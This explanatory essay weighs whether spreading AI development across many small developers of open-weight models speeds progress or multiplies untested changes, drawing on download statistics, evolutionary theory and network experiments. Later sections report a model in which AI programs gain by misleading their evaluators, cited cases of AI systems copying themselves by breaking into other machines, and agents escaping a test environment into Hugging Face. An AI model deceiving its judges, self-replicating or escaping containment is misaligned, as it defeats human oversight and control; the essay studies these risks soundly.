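# Dividing AI development among many small, separate developers: faster improvement or more unchecked change?

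## What is divided, what stays shared, and what is in dispute

Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on AI models, programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data. A handful of companies train the most capable models and keep them on their own machines. Other companies publish theirs, and anybody with a suitable computer can then alter the model and publish the result. AI development can therefore be concentrated in a few large projects or spread across many small groups that work separately, and people disagree about which is better. Some favour spreading it because they expect more ideas and faster progress, while others worry that this would produce many altered models that nobody has tested.

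The Qwen models are the largest example of the spread-out version. Qwen is a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has published more than 460 of them, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Alibaba trains a model and puts it on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Developers elsewhere download it, change it and upload the changed version under a new name. In an August 2026 report that the analyst firm Constellation Research quoted, Hugging Face counted 151,448 such versions of Qwen models on its site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones arriving every day in the first seven months of the year. (Alibaba's own figure is above 300,000. Versions that live outside Hugging Face may explain some of the difference.)

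Some of these versions become starting points for others. The third-largest source of derivatives on the site is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-modify builds, many of them of Qwen models. A developer who starts from an Unsloth build of a Qwen model inherits both Alibaba's and Unsloth's choices and passes them on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps such lineages across 1.86 million models on the site.

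Raw model counts exaggerate both the promise and the danger, because most uploads attract almost no users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined download records covering 1.88 million models on the site. More than a million of them had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together those accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads.

### How developers make a model and change it

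A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it does with an input. To train a model, a developer starts with random weights and feeds in examples. Software measures how far each output is from the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model does something useful. A base model is one that a developer trained from scratch in this way, at large cost. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

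Making a derived model from those weights is far cheaper, and there are several ways to do it. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the base weights, W, on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical questions, producing new weights W + ΔW. An adapter leaves W unchanged and stores only the correction ΔW, usually in compressed form. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, almost 16.8 million numbers, a developer using the common method LoRA (low-rank adaptation) might store the correction as two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which are multiplied together to give ΔW. The two grids hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many as the full grid, so an adapter is small enough to share like a document.

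Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each weight to fewer digits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to about 35, usually with some loss of accuracy. Merging combines models with a common ancestor, in the simplest case by averaging their corresponding weights. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues looked at in detail, quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models stayed a niche at 1.3%.

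People usually judge whether a change is an improvement by using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run and allow comparison, but a score covers only the tasks in the set. A fine-tuned medical model could gain five points on an exam benchmark and also stop refusing requests for dangerous instructions, and the score would reflect only the gain. Verification requires more than a benchmark score. Someone able to find fault with the change must test whether it does what its developer claims and whether it causes serious harm. An unverified change is one that people release or copy before that testing has happened. It may turn out to be helpful, useless or dangerous.

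### Number, size and isolation

"Decentralised" is an unhelpful word here because it covers several things. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, break it into data (who holds the training data), computation (whose machines do the calculating) and coordination (whether anybody directs the participants). For the question of whether division speeds up improvement, it is more useful to ask how many developers there are, how large each one is, and how isolated each is from the rest. A developer here is any organisation, team or person that trains or modifies a model and decides whether to release it.

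The number of developers can grow without the largest getting smaller, because the total stock of computing power is not fixed. A university group that starts fine-tuning Qwen, for example, takes no chips away from Alibaba. If the stock were fixed at C and divided equally among N developers, each would get C/N, so adding developers would make each one smaller.

Isolation is the degree to which groups neither see nor copy one another's work while they search. If a hundred groups of ten people post every result each Friday, and another hundred groups of ten keep their results to themselves for a year, both good and bad ideas will spread far faster among the groups that post, even though the number and size of the groups are the same. The exchange rate is how often groups adopt one another's results. A change in licences or publishing habits can raise or lower it even if no laboratory opens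 or closes.

Isolated groups can still be alike. Two teams that have never heard of each other but fine-tune the same Qwen model on the same public dataset will probably get similar models with similar faults.

Four arrangements cover most of what people propose or already do.

| Arrangement | Developers | Size of each | Isolation | What the arrangement divides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central project | One | Very large | None, as there is no other developer | Tasks within one plan |
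| Several large closed laboratories | A handful | Very large | High for weights, lower for ideas | The search, among a few |
| Many developers modifying open-weight models | Very many | Mostly small | Low where they publish; shared starting points in any case | The modifying, but hardly the base training |
| Many contributors training one shared model | Many contributors, one model | Small shares of a larger total | Almost none | The labour, but not the search |

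Some people support a single central project because it would give control over release, while others fear that control. Today, closed laboratories develop the frontier models. They don't share their weights with one another, but staff move between them and papers circulate.

Many developers modify open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues found that unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% to 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37%. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models together accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. The base models are much less varied. According to the Stanford analysis behind The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. Popular model families also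 tend to keep growing because, as Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* explains, developers who adopt a family create derivatives that attract new users, some of whom build on it too.

For the purpose of trying different ideas, joint training of one shared model is close to a central project, even though it sounds like the most decentralised arrangement. In federated learning, its best-known form, a coordinator sends the current weights W to every contributor. Each one trains for a while on its own data and sends back a correction. The coordinator averages the n corrections, so that the new weights are W + (ΔW₁ + … + ΔWₙ)/n, and sends these out for the next round. Every contributor starts each round with the same weights and the same design, so a poor design affects all of them. Singh and colleagues object that the coordinator holds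 too much control, and note that newer peer-to-peer versions do without one. Removing the coordinator changes who is in charge, but the contributors are still improving one model.

### How far open models trail

Small developers can only modify models that somebody has published, so it matters how good those models are. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, from May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they measured the time since the leading model was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's central estimate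 to be higher than the leading model's, the lag is six months. The gap averaged 8 points on the index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The true gap is probably wider. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones, and that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a second estimate, based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

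None of this shows that small groups can nearly keep up with large ones, because the open models near the top of Epoch's table come from companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, which spend heavily on training and then publish their models. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, far more than a hobbyist or a typical university group can pay for. The four-month gap measures how late a strong base model reaches the developers who modify it. The index was not built to measure how much they then improve it.

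### The case for spreading the work, and the worry

In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist and Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski grants that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He also grants that centralising access can seem reasonable to anyone who takes those risks seriously. But he objects that centralising access lets a few private companies decide who may work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering progressed because talented people could challenge assumptions in the open and discover mistakes, and writes that "safety is error correction." He adds that researchers with less money than the big laboratories may be driven to architectures, evaluations and alignment techniques (ways of making a model do what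 its developers intend) that the laboratories overlook.

Konwinski, though, wants a well-funded research commons with frontier-scale computing, shared across institutions, and he concedes that it would not match the largest private budgets. Many people would share one large pool of resources, so his essay offers little support for splitting the field into small groups that work apart. His examples also support him less than they seem to, because a regulator must review the evidence before an airliner carries passengers and, ordinarily, before a new drug reaches pharmacies. Open criticism helped both fields a great deal, but it worked alongside these compulsory checks, and a developer who uploads a modified model to Hugging Face faces no comparable check.

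In a 2026 essay, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that an "architecture of participation", a design that lets anyone add to a system without asking permission, matters more for AI than whether a laboratory releases its weights. He draws on the history of web servers. In the 1990s Netscape and Microsoft packed features into theirs, while the Apache project kept its server small, with a clean layer where anyone could attach an extension, and Apache won. In O'Reilly's view, a field stays open when people can easily swap one component for a better one. He also fears that one or two dominant closed models will reduce diversity. He cites Drew Breunig, who avoided the popular web framework React on a recent project because every model is so proficient with it that using it means shipping the average of what everyone else ships.

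After reading a draft, O'Reilly's colleague Addy Osmani added that almost nobody he works with tinkers with weights, but that they constantly rewrite the harness, meaning the instructions, tools and context files around the model. This is one engineer's impression, and people are modifying weights to produce those 200 Qwen derivatives a day. But if he is right about where most of the tinkering happens, a good part of it is fairly easy to check. A programmer can read a harness and undo a bad edit, whereas nobody can read several billion weights and see what fine-tuning did to them. Apache's extensions were also readable, so they are a better precedent for harnesses than for derived models.

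The opposing worry is that more independent modifiers make more changes without adding people to check them. Outsiders also have less information about what models were trained on. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Large base developers withhold data as well as small modifiers, so the fall does not show that small groups are careless. But when data is withheld, anyone downstream can test a model's behaviour but cannot look up what it learned from. Singh and colleagues, who favour decentralised AI, admit that anonymous participants could plant hidden behaviour in a shared model and that catching them is harder without a central authority.

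### What the answer turns on

Both sides can be right. A hundred groups might find a better training method sooner than one group would, but also release four hundred variants that nobody examined. Whether the faster improvement justifies the unexamined releases depends on a few quantities that differ between kinds of AI work.

Many separate developers can release more versions than testers can check. If developers release 200 versions a day and testers can examine 20 properly, 180 go out without proper testing. That is tolerable if the testers pick the versions that people will use, but much less so if developers build other versions from one that nobody noticed. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* proposes dividing the checking even where production stays concentrated, so that a medical licensing body, a malpractice insurer and a procurement officer can each refuse a tool on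 their own grounds.

How much harm a missed flaw can do depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own machines can withdraw it within hours, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

Small groups are at a disadvantage wherever good results need a large machine. The Cosmos Institute essay repeats Karl Marx's charge against the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, that changing who owns a production process does not decentralise it if the process itself requires centralisation. The charge applies most strongly to training base models and much less to adapters, since a small team can afford to make dozens of them.

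A hundred groups amount to fewer than a hundred separate attempts if they are not fully independent. The effective number of developers is the number of fully independent developers that would give as much diversity as the actual ones. It could be quite small for a hundred groups that use the same base model and the same data.

The last quantity is ruggedness, a property of the problem. On a smooth problem, each small improvement leads toward the best solution, so a large team that shares everything will reach it and has little to gain from splitting up. A rugged problem has many solutions that are better than all similar ones but still not the best, and developers may have to try something worse before they find something better. Developers who always copy the current leader will get stuck on such a problem, so it can help to leave some groups alone while their results are still bad.

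## Why small separate populations can adapt faster, and whether the comparison fits AI

Population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited traits spread, has a version of the idea that leaving some groups alone can help. In the early 1930s the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape in which height stands for fitness, meaning how many offspring an organism leaves. Natural selection moves a population uphill. A rugged problem is a landscape with many peaks separated by valleys. A population that reaches a low peak stays there, because every small step away leads down.

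Wright thought a species could escape if it lived in many small, partly separate groups. His shifting balance theory describes three phases. In the first, chance changes how common genes are in a small group, which geneticists call drift. Some individuals leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, and in a group of fifty this can spread even a slightly harmful gene to every member. Drift can carry a group off its peak and into the valley. In the second phase, selection pushes the group uphill again, sometimes onto a higher peak. In the third, the successful group grows and sends out migrants, whose genes spread until the whole species has moved to the higher peak.

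Ronald Fisher, the English statistician and geneticist, thought large populations adapted better without being divided into small groups. Large populations produce more mutations, so useful ones appear sooner, and chance rarely overrides selection. Fisher thought most adaptation came from many genes of small effect, each of which could spread because it was beneficial by itself. He also doubted that populations often get stuck, because when thousands of genes can vary, there should be few combinations that every small change makes worse.

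In 1997 Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli published a critique of Wright's theory in the journal *Evolution*. They granted that drift and local selection can sometimes move a group from one peak to another, but they doubted that the result would spread, because migrants arrive a few at a time and interbreed with the locals, which breaks up the gene combination that made the migrants' group successful. They also found few cases in nature that Wright's full process explains better than ordinary selection in a large population. Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied in 1998 that many species live in small groups that die out and start again. They added that drift can help selection when genes interact, because it can turn variation that depends on gene combinations into variation that selection can act on directly. The two sides were still arguing in print in 2000.

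Much of that argument is about how often Wright's process has happened in nature, which matters little for AI. The objection about interbreeding matters even less, because a developer who adopts another group's model copies all of it.

### Crossing a valley with seven groups

It is easier to work out when subdivision would help than to find out how often it did. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, worked out when it would help in a deliberately simple case, where the organisms are asexual, so each parent passes on its whole genome.

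Every individual starts as type 0. One mutation turns it into type 1, which is as good as type 0 or slightly worse. A second mutation turns type 1 into type 2, which is better than both. The population is divided into D groups of equal size, and occasionally two individuals from different groups swap places. The question is how long it takes, on average, until every individual is type 2.

Take one small group on its own. Type 1 has to take over by drift, and then type 2 has to appear and take over by selection. The takeover by type 1 is the slow part. It is a lucky event with the same small chance r in every unit of time, so the average wait is 1/r. If D groups wait independently, the chance that one of them gets lucky in any unit of time is about D × r, and the average wait for the fastest is 1/(D × r). In other words:

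average time for the fastest group ≈ average time for one group ÷ D

The fair comparison for a divided population, though, is an undivided one of the same total size, rather than a single small group. In the undivided population, type 2 can arise within a small, short-lived minority of type 1s and spread without type 1 ever having to take over. Geneticists call this tunnelling, and a population seven times larger tunnels seven times faster on average.

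Dividing the population therefore gives no gain if the separate groups are large enough to tunnel too. If the undivided population crosses in 100 days, each of seven groups one-seventh its size takes 700 days on average, and the fastest of the seven takes 700 ÷ 7 = 100 days.

The groups have to be small enough for type 1 mutants to take over by drift. The gain is easiest to see when type 1 is neutral and even the undivided population is small enough to cross by drift. A population seven times larger produces seven times as many type 1 mutants, but each is one-seventh as likely to take over, so the crossing time doesn't depend on population size. Seven separate groups can then cross up to seven times sooner than one population of the same total size.

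How close they get to that depends on migration, and Bitbol and Schwab derive two conditions on its rate. Migration must be rare enough that a group that has switched to type 1 can produce type 2 before type 0 migrants take it over. It must also be frequent enough that type 2 spreads from the first group that has it to the others in less time than that group took to produce it.

They checked the theory by simulation. In their main example, with seven groups, the divided population crossed 6.54 times faster than one isolated group, close to the limit of 7. It also crossed 3.47 times faster than the undivided population. A single isolated group therefore took almost twice as long as the undivided population, so the gain from division came entirely from having seven tries and sharing the first success. The migration rate did not have to be exactly right. The highest rate in the predicted best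 range was 359 times the lowest, and division still helped somewhat outside that range.

The advantage disappears if the migration rate is far enough outside that range. With constant migration, the seven groups behave like one population. With almost none, each group has to find type 2 for itself, so the slowest group determines the total time. Splitting the same population into more groups raises the possible speedup but narrows the range of suitable migration rates, because the discovery has to spread to more groups. With enough groups, no rate meets both conditions. In the simulations, the crossing time then levelled off, so many different ways of dividing the population worked about equally well.

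Bitbol and Schwab also modeled one large population surrounded by small satellites. At suitable migration rates, the large population crossed the fitness valley about as fast as the fastest satellite. This arrangement resembles today's AI industry more than seven equal groups do, so a field could get the benefit without breaking up its largest projects.

### What bacteria and yeast did

Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, tested how population size affects adaptation in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They kept small populations of about 500,000 cells and large ones of about 25 million for 500 generations. One set lived on glucose alone, where earlier work suggested that populations improve in similar ways, and the other in a diluted broth with many nutrients, which offers more ways to improve.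 Each medium had 48 small populations, which together held about as many cells as one large one. The researchers then let 24 of the small populations and all six large ones compete against their ancestor.

The large populations adapted faster on glucose, as Fisher would have expected. In the broth, the small populations did better on average and differed more from one another. The team followed twelve of the small populations. Three ended up fitter than the fittest large population, but they had been less fit than the other nine at generation 100, so anyone keeping only the fittest at that point would have discarded them.

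The experiment had no migration, so it shows that small populations can find better solutions but not whether those solutions would spread. The researchers could not measure how rugged each environment was, so they inferred it and then ran simulations in which they set the ruggedness. A few small populations again beat the best large ones on the rugged landscape, but not on the smooth one.

*The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes* (Handel and Rozen, 2009) reports a larger set of simulations, in which populations started from 100, 10,000 or a million bacteria, with 100 runs of each size on each of 50 very rugged landscapes. The medium populations beat the large ones in about 22% of comparisons, ranging from 2% to 54% depending on the landscape. This advantage disappeared on nearly smooth landscapes. The smallest populations almost never beat the large ones. They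 adapted too slowly, and when the runs ended, an average of 29 of their 50 possible mutations would still have improved them.

A single medium population therefore usually loses to a large one. But a hundred medium populations contain as many bacteria in total as one large population, and if each had an independent 2% chance of beating it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The real chance could be much lower, because some of the medium populations' wins may have come from runs in which the large population did unusually badly.

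Experiments that include migration have had mixed results, as Bitbol and Schwab note. One clear negative result came from a 2012 yeast experiment by Sergey Kryazhimskiy, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai. They evolved almost a thousand asexual populations with different degrees of subdivision and found that subdivision slowed adaptation. On average, even the luckiest groups in the divided populations adapted no better than the well-mixed populations. Useful mutations in that environment apparently did not depend on harmful ones arising first, so spreading them quickly mattered more than keeping groups separate.

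### The cost of being small

Drift can spread a harmful mutation that leads to something better, but it can also spread one that doesn't. In the Moran model, a standard model of a population of fixed size, the descendants of a single mutant that reproduces 1% less than the others have about a 1 in 170 chance of eventually taking over a population of 100, and about a 1 in 2.3 million chance in a population of 1,000. The larger population produces ten times as many such mutants, but that is far too few to make up for the lower chance.

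Small populations can accumulate harmful mutations in this way, and they also wait longer for good ones. Rozen and colleagues report that having fewer highly beneficial mutations available hurt many of their small populations, though a few did very well. In Wright's theory, the bad results stay mostly local because successful groups send out more migrants. Bitbol and Schwab's model doesn't need successful groups to send more migrants. The swaps are random, and type 2 spreads because it does better wherever it lands. In both cases, every newcomer has to survive and reproduce to spread. A developer who downloads another group's model relies on its benchmark score or popularity, but a model with a hidden flaw can still score well and be popular.

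### Changes that somebody designed

Drift has no close counterpart in AI. A bacterial population enters a valley by accident, which is likely only if the population is small, but a research team can enter one on purpose. A team that believes in a new architecture can put up with a year of poor scores, even inside a very large company. It can also save every version, so a failed attempt uses time and computing power but does not destroy the old model. One central project could in principle run ten separate branches and protect the weak ones.

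The biological case for small groups then depends on how organisations manage AI development. It holds if a single organisation, with one budget and one set of benchmarks, tends to close branches that score badly, and if separate organisations keep some of them going. That may well be true, but population genetics can't establish it. Experiments with groups of people and AI agents are better evidence.

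The two migration conditions apply to AI more easily, though they suggest that independence would be harder to maintain than the spread of good results. A developer can adopt a better model in an afternoon, so good results spread quickly enough. But suppose a new training method needs twelve months to catch up with the standard one, and most small groups switch to the latest open-weight model every four months. The method will probably be dropped long before it catches up, unless the group developing it ignores other groups' releases.

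Fisher's doubt about peaks also applies to AI. Training adjusts billions of weights at once, and with so many directions available there may be few dead ends. Between training runs, developers make choices about architecture, data and objectives. These choices are far fewer and depend more on one another, so if valleys matter in AI, they are more likely to be found there.

AI also has better ways of passing on improvements than living things do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, points out that AI systems could inherit traits acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for a helpful mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares copying code between unrelated systems to bacteria picking up antibiotic-resistance genes from other lineages.

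This kind of copying can make earlier separation more valuable. Crona (2018), in *Recombination and peak jumping*, considers organisms with four genes, each either changed (1) or unchanged (0). Starting from 0000, one group gets stuck at 1100 and another at 0011. The best type is 1111, but each group could only reach it through intermediates that do worse than its current type. If the two groups exchange genes, they can produce 1111 directly. Crona found a possible real case in TEM, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Of the 16 possible combinations of four mutations, doctors have found eight in patients, including the one with all four mutations but none with exactly three.

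The exchange must be rare, or it will break up the best combination as fast as it creates it. Crona proves that the best type can be expected to spread if the proportion of individuals that exchange genes stays below

(w₁ − w₂) ÷ (w₁ + w₂)

where w₁ is the fitness of the best type and w₂ that of the runner-up. With a 10% advantage, this limit is just under 5%. AI developers can mostly ignore it, because they can keep the best model on file while they go on merging others. They still need different models to merge, and a hundred near-identical versions of one base model give them little to combine.

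### The Price equation and models that mislead their judges

Random mutation is not essential to evolutionary theory. In the early 1970s George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that separates two causes of change in a population, whatever produces the variation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses it as a starting point. For any trait z that can be measured in each type n:

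change in average z = Cov(f ÷ f̄, z) + Σ pₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

The covariance is the selection term, where f is fitness, the number of descendants a type leaves, and f̄ is average fitness. It is positive if types with more of the trait leave more descendants. The sum is the modification term, which Harris calls the mutation term. It adds up the differences between each type's trait value, zₙ, and the average value among that type's offspring, z′ₙ, with each difference weighted by pₙ, the type's share of all offspring.

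Suppose two base models are equally common. Model A refuses 90% of dangerous requests and model B refuses 70%, so the average is 80%. Developers make three times as many derived models from B, perhaps because it is easier to use. If nothing else changed, a quarter of the new generation would come from A and three quarters from B, and the average would fall to 75%, so the selection term is −5 points. If fine-tuning also lowers the refusal rate of derived models by an average of 4 points, the modification term is −4 and the new average is 71%, even though nobody wanted less safe models.

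In nature, the modification term for fitness is usually negative because most mutations do harm. When people or AI systems design the changes, the term can be large and positive, but only for traits that somebody tries to improve and can measure. For unmeasured side effects, it can be negative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found changes on Hugging Face that tended in one direction.

In Harris's own model, AI programs design their successors, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give its descendants. Possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, and no lineage returns to an earlier point. Fitness need not rise over time, because a program that does well today may design poor successors. Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does.

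Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy always reproduces itself exactly, so later mistakes cannot erase a gain. An archive of good versions would protect gains in a similar way.

He then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one that a program earns by being useful and one that it earns by misleading the people who evaluate it. If both parts have upper limits, and programs can approach both limits at once, then under the same conditions the population average of each part rises to its limit. This is because total fitness approaches its maximum, the sum of the two limits, and it could not do so if either part stayed below its limit.

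The population ends up as useful as possible and also as misleading as possible. This result depends heavily on the assumption that programs can approach both limits together. If misleading evaluators made programs less useful, the outcome would depend on which trait did more to help programs reproduce. Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated, objective tests, which would remove the reward for misleading people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

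Harris also shows that if one bad program can cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can be terrible even while nearly all programs approach the best fitness.

His model leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging or reuse of code, so it can't show whether separate lineages do better than one. The selection for misleading behaviour would arise just as readily in a single laboratory whose staff keep the models they find most convincing. Dividing development adds judges, which helps if different things fool them, but helps very little if most small developers judge their models by the same leaderboard.

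### Breeding or natural selection

In Harris's model, people still control the funding. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 PNAS paper by the virus researcher Müller, the AI researcher Steels and the theoretical biologist Szathmáry, considers what could happen if people lost that control. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, is an example of an ecosystem scenario. Its programs competed for memory and processing time, and parasites emerged without anyone selecting for them.

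The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS, arguing that AI is domesticated and that the danger is further off than the three believe. In a longer piece, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he writes that companies, regulators and customers select for helpful and obedient systems, and that such selection does not produce selfish ones. He and Simon Friederich had already accepted in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, so the disagreement is mostly about how near that is.

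They disagree, for example, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to rewrite them and tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents produce offspring, so it still counts as breeding.

They also disagree about whether domestication is reassuring. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the size of corn stalks, which had no effect on whether people could control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap between humans and AI that control depends on. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which now play far better than the best humans but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so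 it is a weak guide to agents that run code and use the internet.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other machines. They concede that such copying would not itself be evolution, but say it would make uncontrolled evolution possible. They want regulation before the evidence is complete because of the stakes.

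In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and looks for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. He objects that the precautionary principle ignores what is lost by forgoing a technology, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. A reader commenting on the essay cited the July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident is a reason to doubt that containment will hold, but evolution would also require copies that inherit differences and survive at different rates because of them.

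In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) complain that nobody has turned the distinction between breeders and ecosystems into something a regulator could measure. They propose that risk assessments examine the whole system around a model and check whether it has become able to evolve.

The part of the exchange about open-weight models is the most relevant to dividing AI development. Müller and colleagues wrote that where copying is easy and many people do the selecting, the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." They expected some users to select for engagement, for getting past filters or for use in attacks, even if the original developer had selected for safety. Boudry replied that selection by many people is still breeding, as when medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan. He thinks varied aims make it less likely that all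 AI systems will converge on one dangerous type.

Boudry is probably right that this is not blind natural selection, but deliberate selection can also spread unverified changes. The Price equation applies to breeders as much as to wild populations, and breeders do spread unintended traits. People who bred dogs for flat faces, for example, also gave them breathing problems. The point about varied aims is stronger, because variety does protect against every system failing in the same way, but only if the breeders start from different stock or select for different traits.

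Müller and colleagues say the reproduction of AI systems must stay under complete and centralised human control, according to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. This remedy conflicts with any division of AI development. For open-weight models, such a rule could cover future releases and the services that run them, but not the copies people already have.

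## What experiments with groups of people and AI agents show

Management researchers, psychologists and philosophers of science have studied the value of separation by giving a group of people or programs a problem, keeping the group's size fixed, and changing only who can see whose results.

A made-up example shows how a group can do better when its members see less of one another's results. Ten people are each working on a design. Ann's scores 60, and she can improve it to 70 at most. Zoe's scores 40 but gains 5 points a round and would eventually reach 100. If all ten see one another's scores, Zoe and the other eight copy Ann's design in the next round, and the whole group ends at 70.

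Now suppose the ten sit in a line and each sees only the people on either side. Ann's design takes nine rounds to reach Zoe at the far end. By then Zoe's own design scores 85, so she keeps it, and it starts to spread back along the line. The group ends at 100, but Ann waits another nine rounds for the better design, and people in the middle spend several rounds on worse designs than full sharing would have given them.

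### A fast start or a better finish

Lazer and Friedman found this pattern in a simulation described in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (final version 2007). Each of 100 agents held a solution, a string of 20 zeros and ones. In each round, an agent copied the best solution among its contacts if that solution scored higher than its own. Otherwise, it tried changing one digit and kept the change if its score went up.

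The scores came from an NK landscape, a standard way to make a problem as rugged as the researcher wants. N is the number of digits, and each digit's contribution to the score depends on its own value and those of K others. With K = 0, an agent can optimize each digit separately, so there is only one peak. With K = 5, the value used here, changing one digit alters about six contributions, which creates many peaks.

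On these rugged problems, well-connected agents did better at first and worse in the long run than poorly connected ones. Letting agents copy more often had the same effect as adding links. For AI developers, sharing less often can therefore partly substitute for having fewer links, and vice versa. Groups that publish everything once a year may stay as different from one another as groups that publish constantly to a few neighbours.

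### Experiments with people point both ways

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), participants guessed numbers, received a score for each guess and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. In one experiment, two solutions were equally good, but members of a group still tended to settle on the same one. In two others, the best network depended on the problem. Fully connected groups did best when the scores rose toward a single peak. When there were three peaks, groups did best in a small-world network, in which people mostly see their neighbours but a few links reach across the group. When the only good answer was a narrow spike with no slope leading to it, groups did best in a ring where everyone saw only those nearby.

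In 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested whether separate groups can produce work that can be combined later. Groups of six people developed virtual remedies in a computer game. Remedies could be improved along two separate lines, and the most complex ones needed ingredients from both. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was ahead, so the group soon worked on only one line. Partly connected groups kept both lines going and made complex remedies that no fully connected group produced. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI systems, treats this as the same advantage that sparse networks have on rugged problems. The experiment favours separation by design, since the best remedies required both lines of work. Whether AI research is often like that is an open question, though merging two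 models fine-tuned for different skills is at least a similar case.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts report the main contrary result in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). They ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the highest payoff over 15 rounds. The map had one main peak and many lower ones. Each participant saw the choices and payoffs of three others, and the researchers varied how these links were arranged, so that the average path for information between two people ranged from about two steps to almost four. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even though this kind of problem should have favoured longer ones.

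*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of the original games and found that each extra step of average distance lowered scores by 4.65 points per choice. That is a difference of almost 8 points between the network with the shortest average distance (2.20 steps) and the one with the longest (3.87). But the games used only eight networks, and when the researchers averaged the games within each network, the slope was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.082). The result is suggestive and its direction is probably right, but it is weaker evidence than 232 independent games would provide.

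It also doesn't test full sharing, because everyone saw only three people out of 15. Even the "efficient" networks were therefore sparse compared with Lazer and Friedman's fully connected one. Fifteen rounds may also be too few for a slow starter to catch up, particularly when participants earn money in every round.

Data science is closer to what AI developers do. *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, a 2020 paper by Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, reports 16 competitions in which data scientists looked for solutions to difficult statistical modelling problems. The researchers recruited 20 people at a time and randomly assigned them to an efficient or an inefficient network. In every competition, the best solution and the average solution were both better in the inefficient network.

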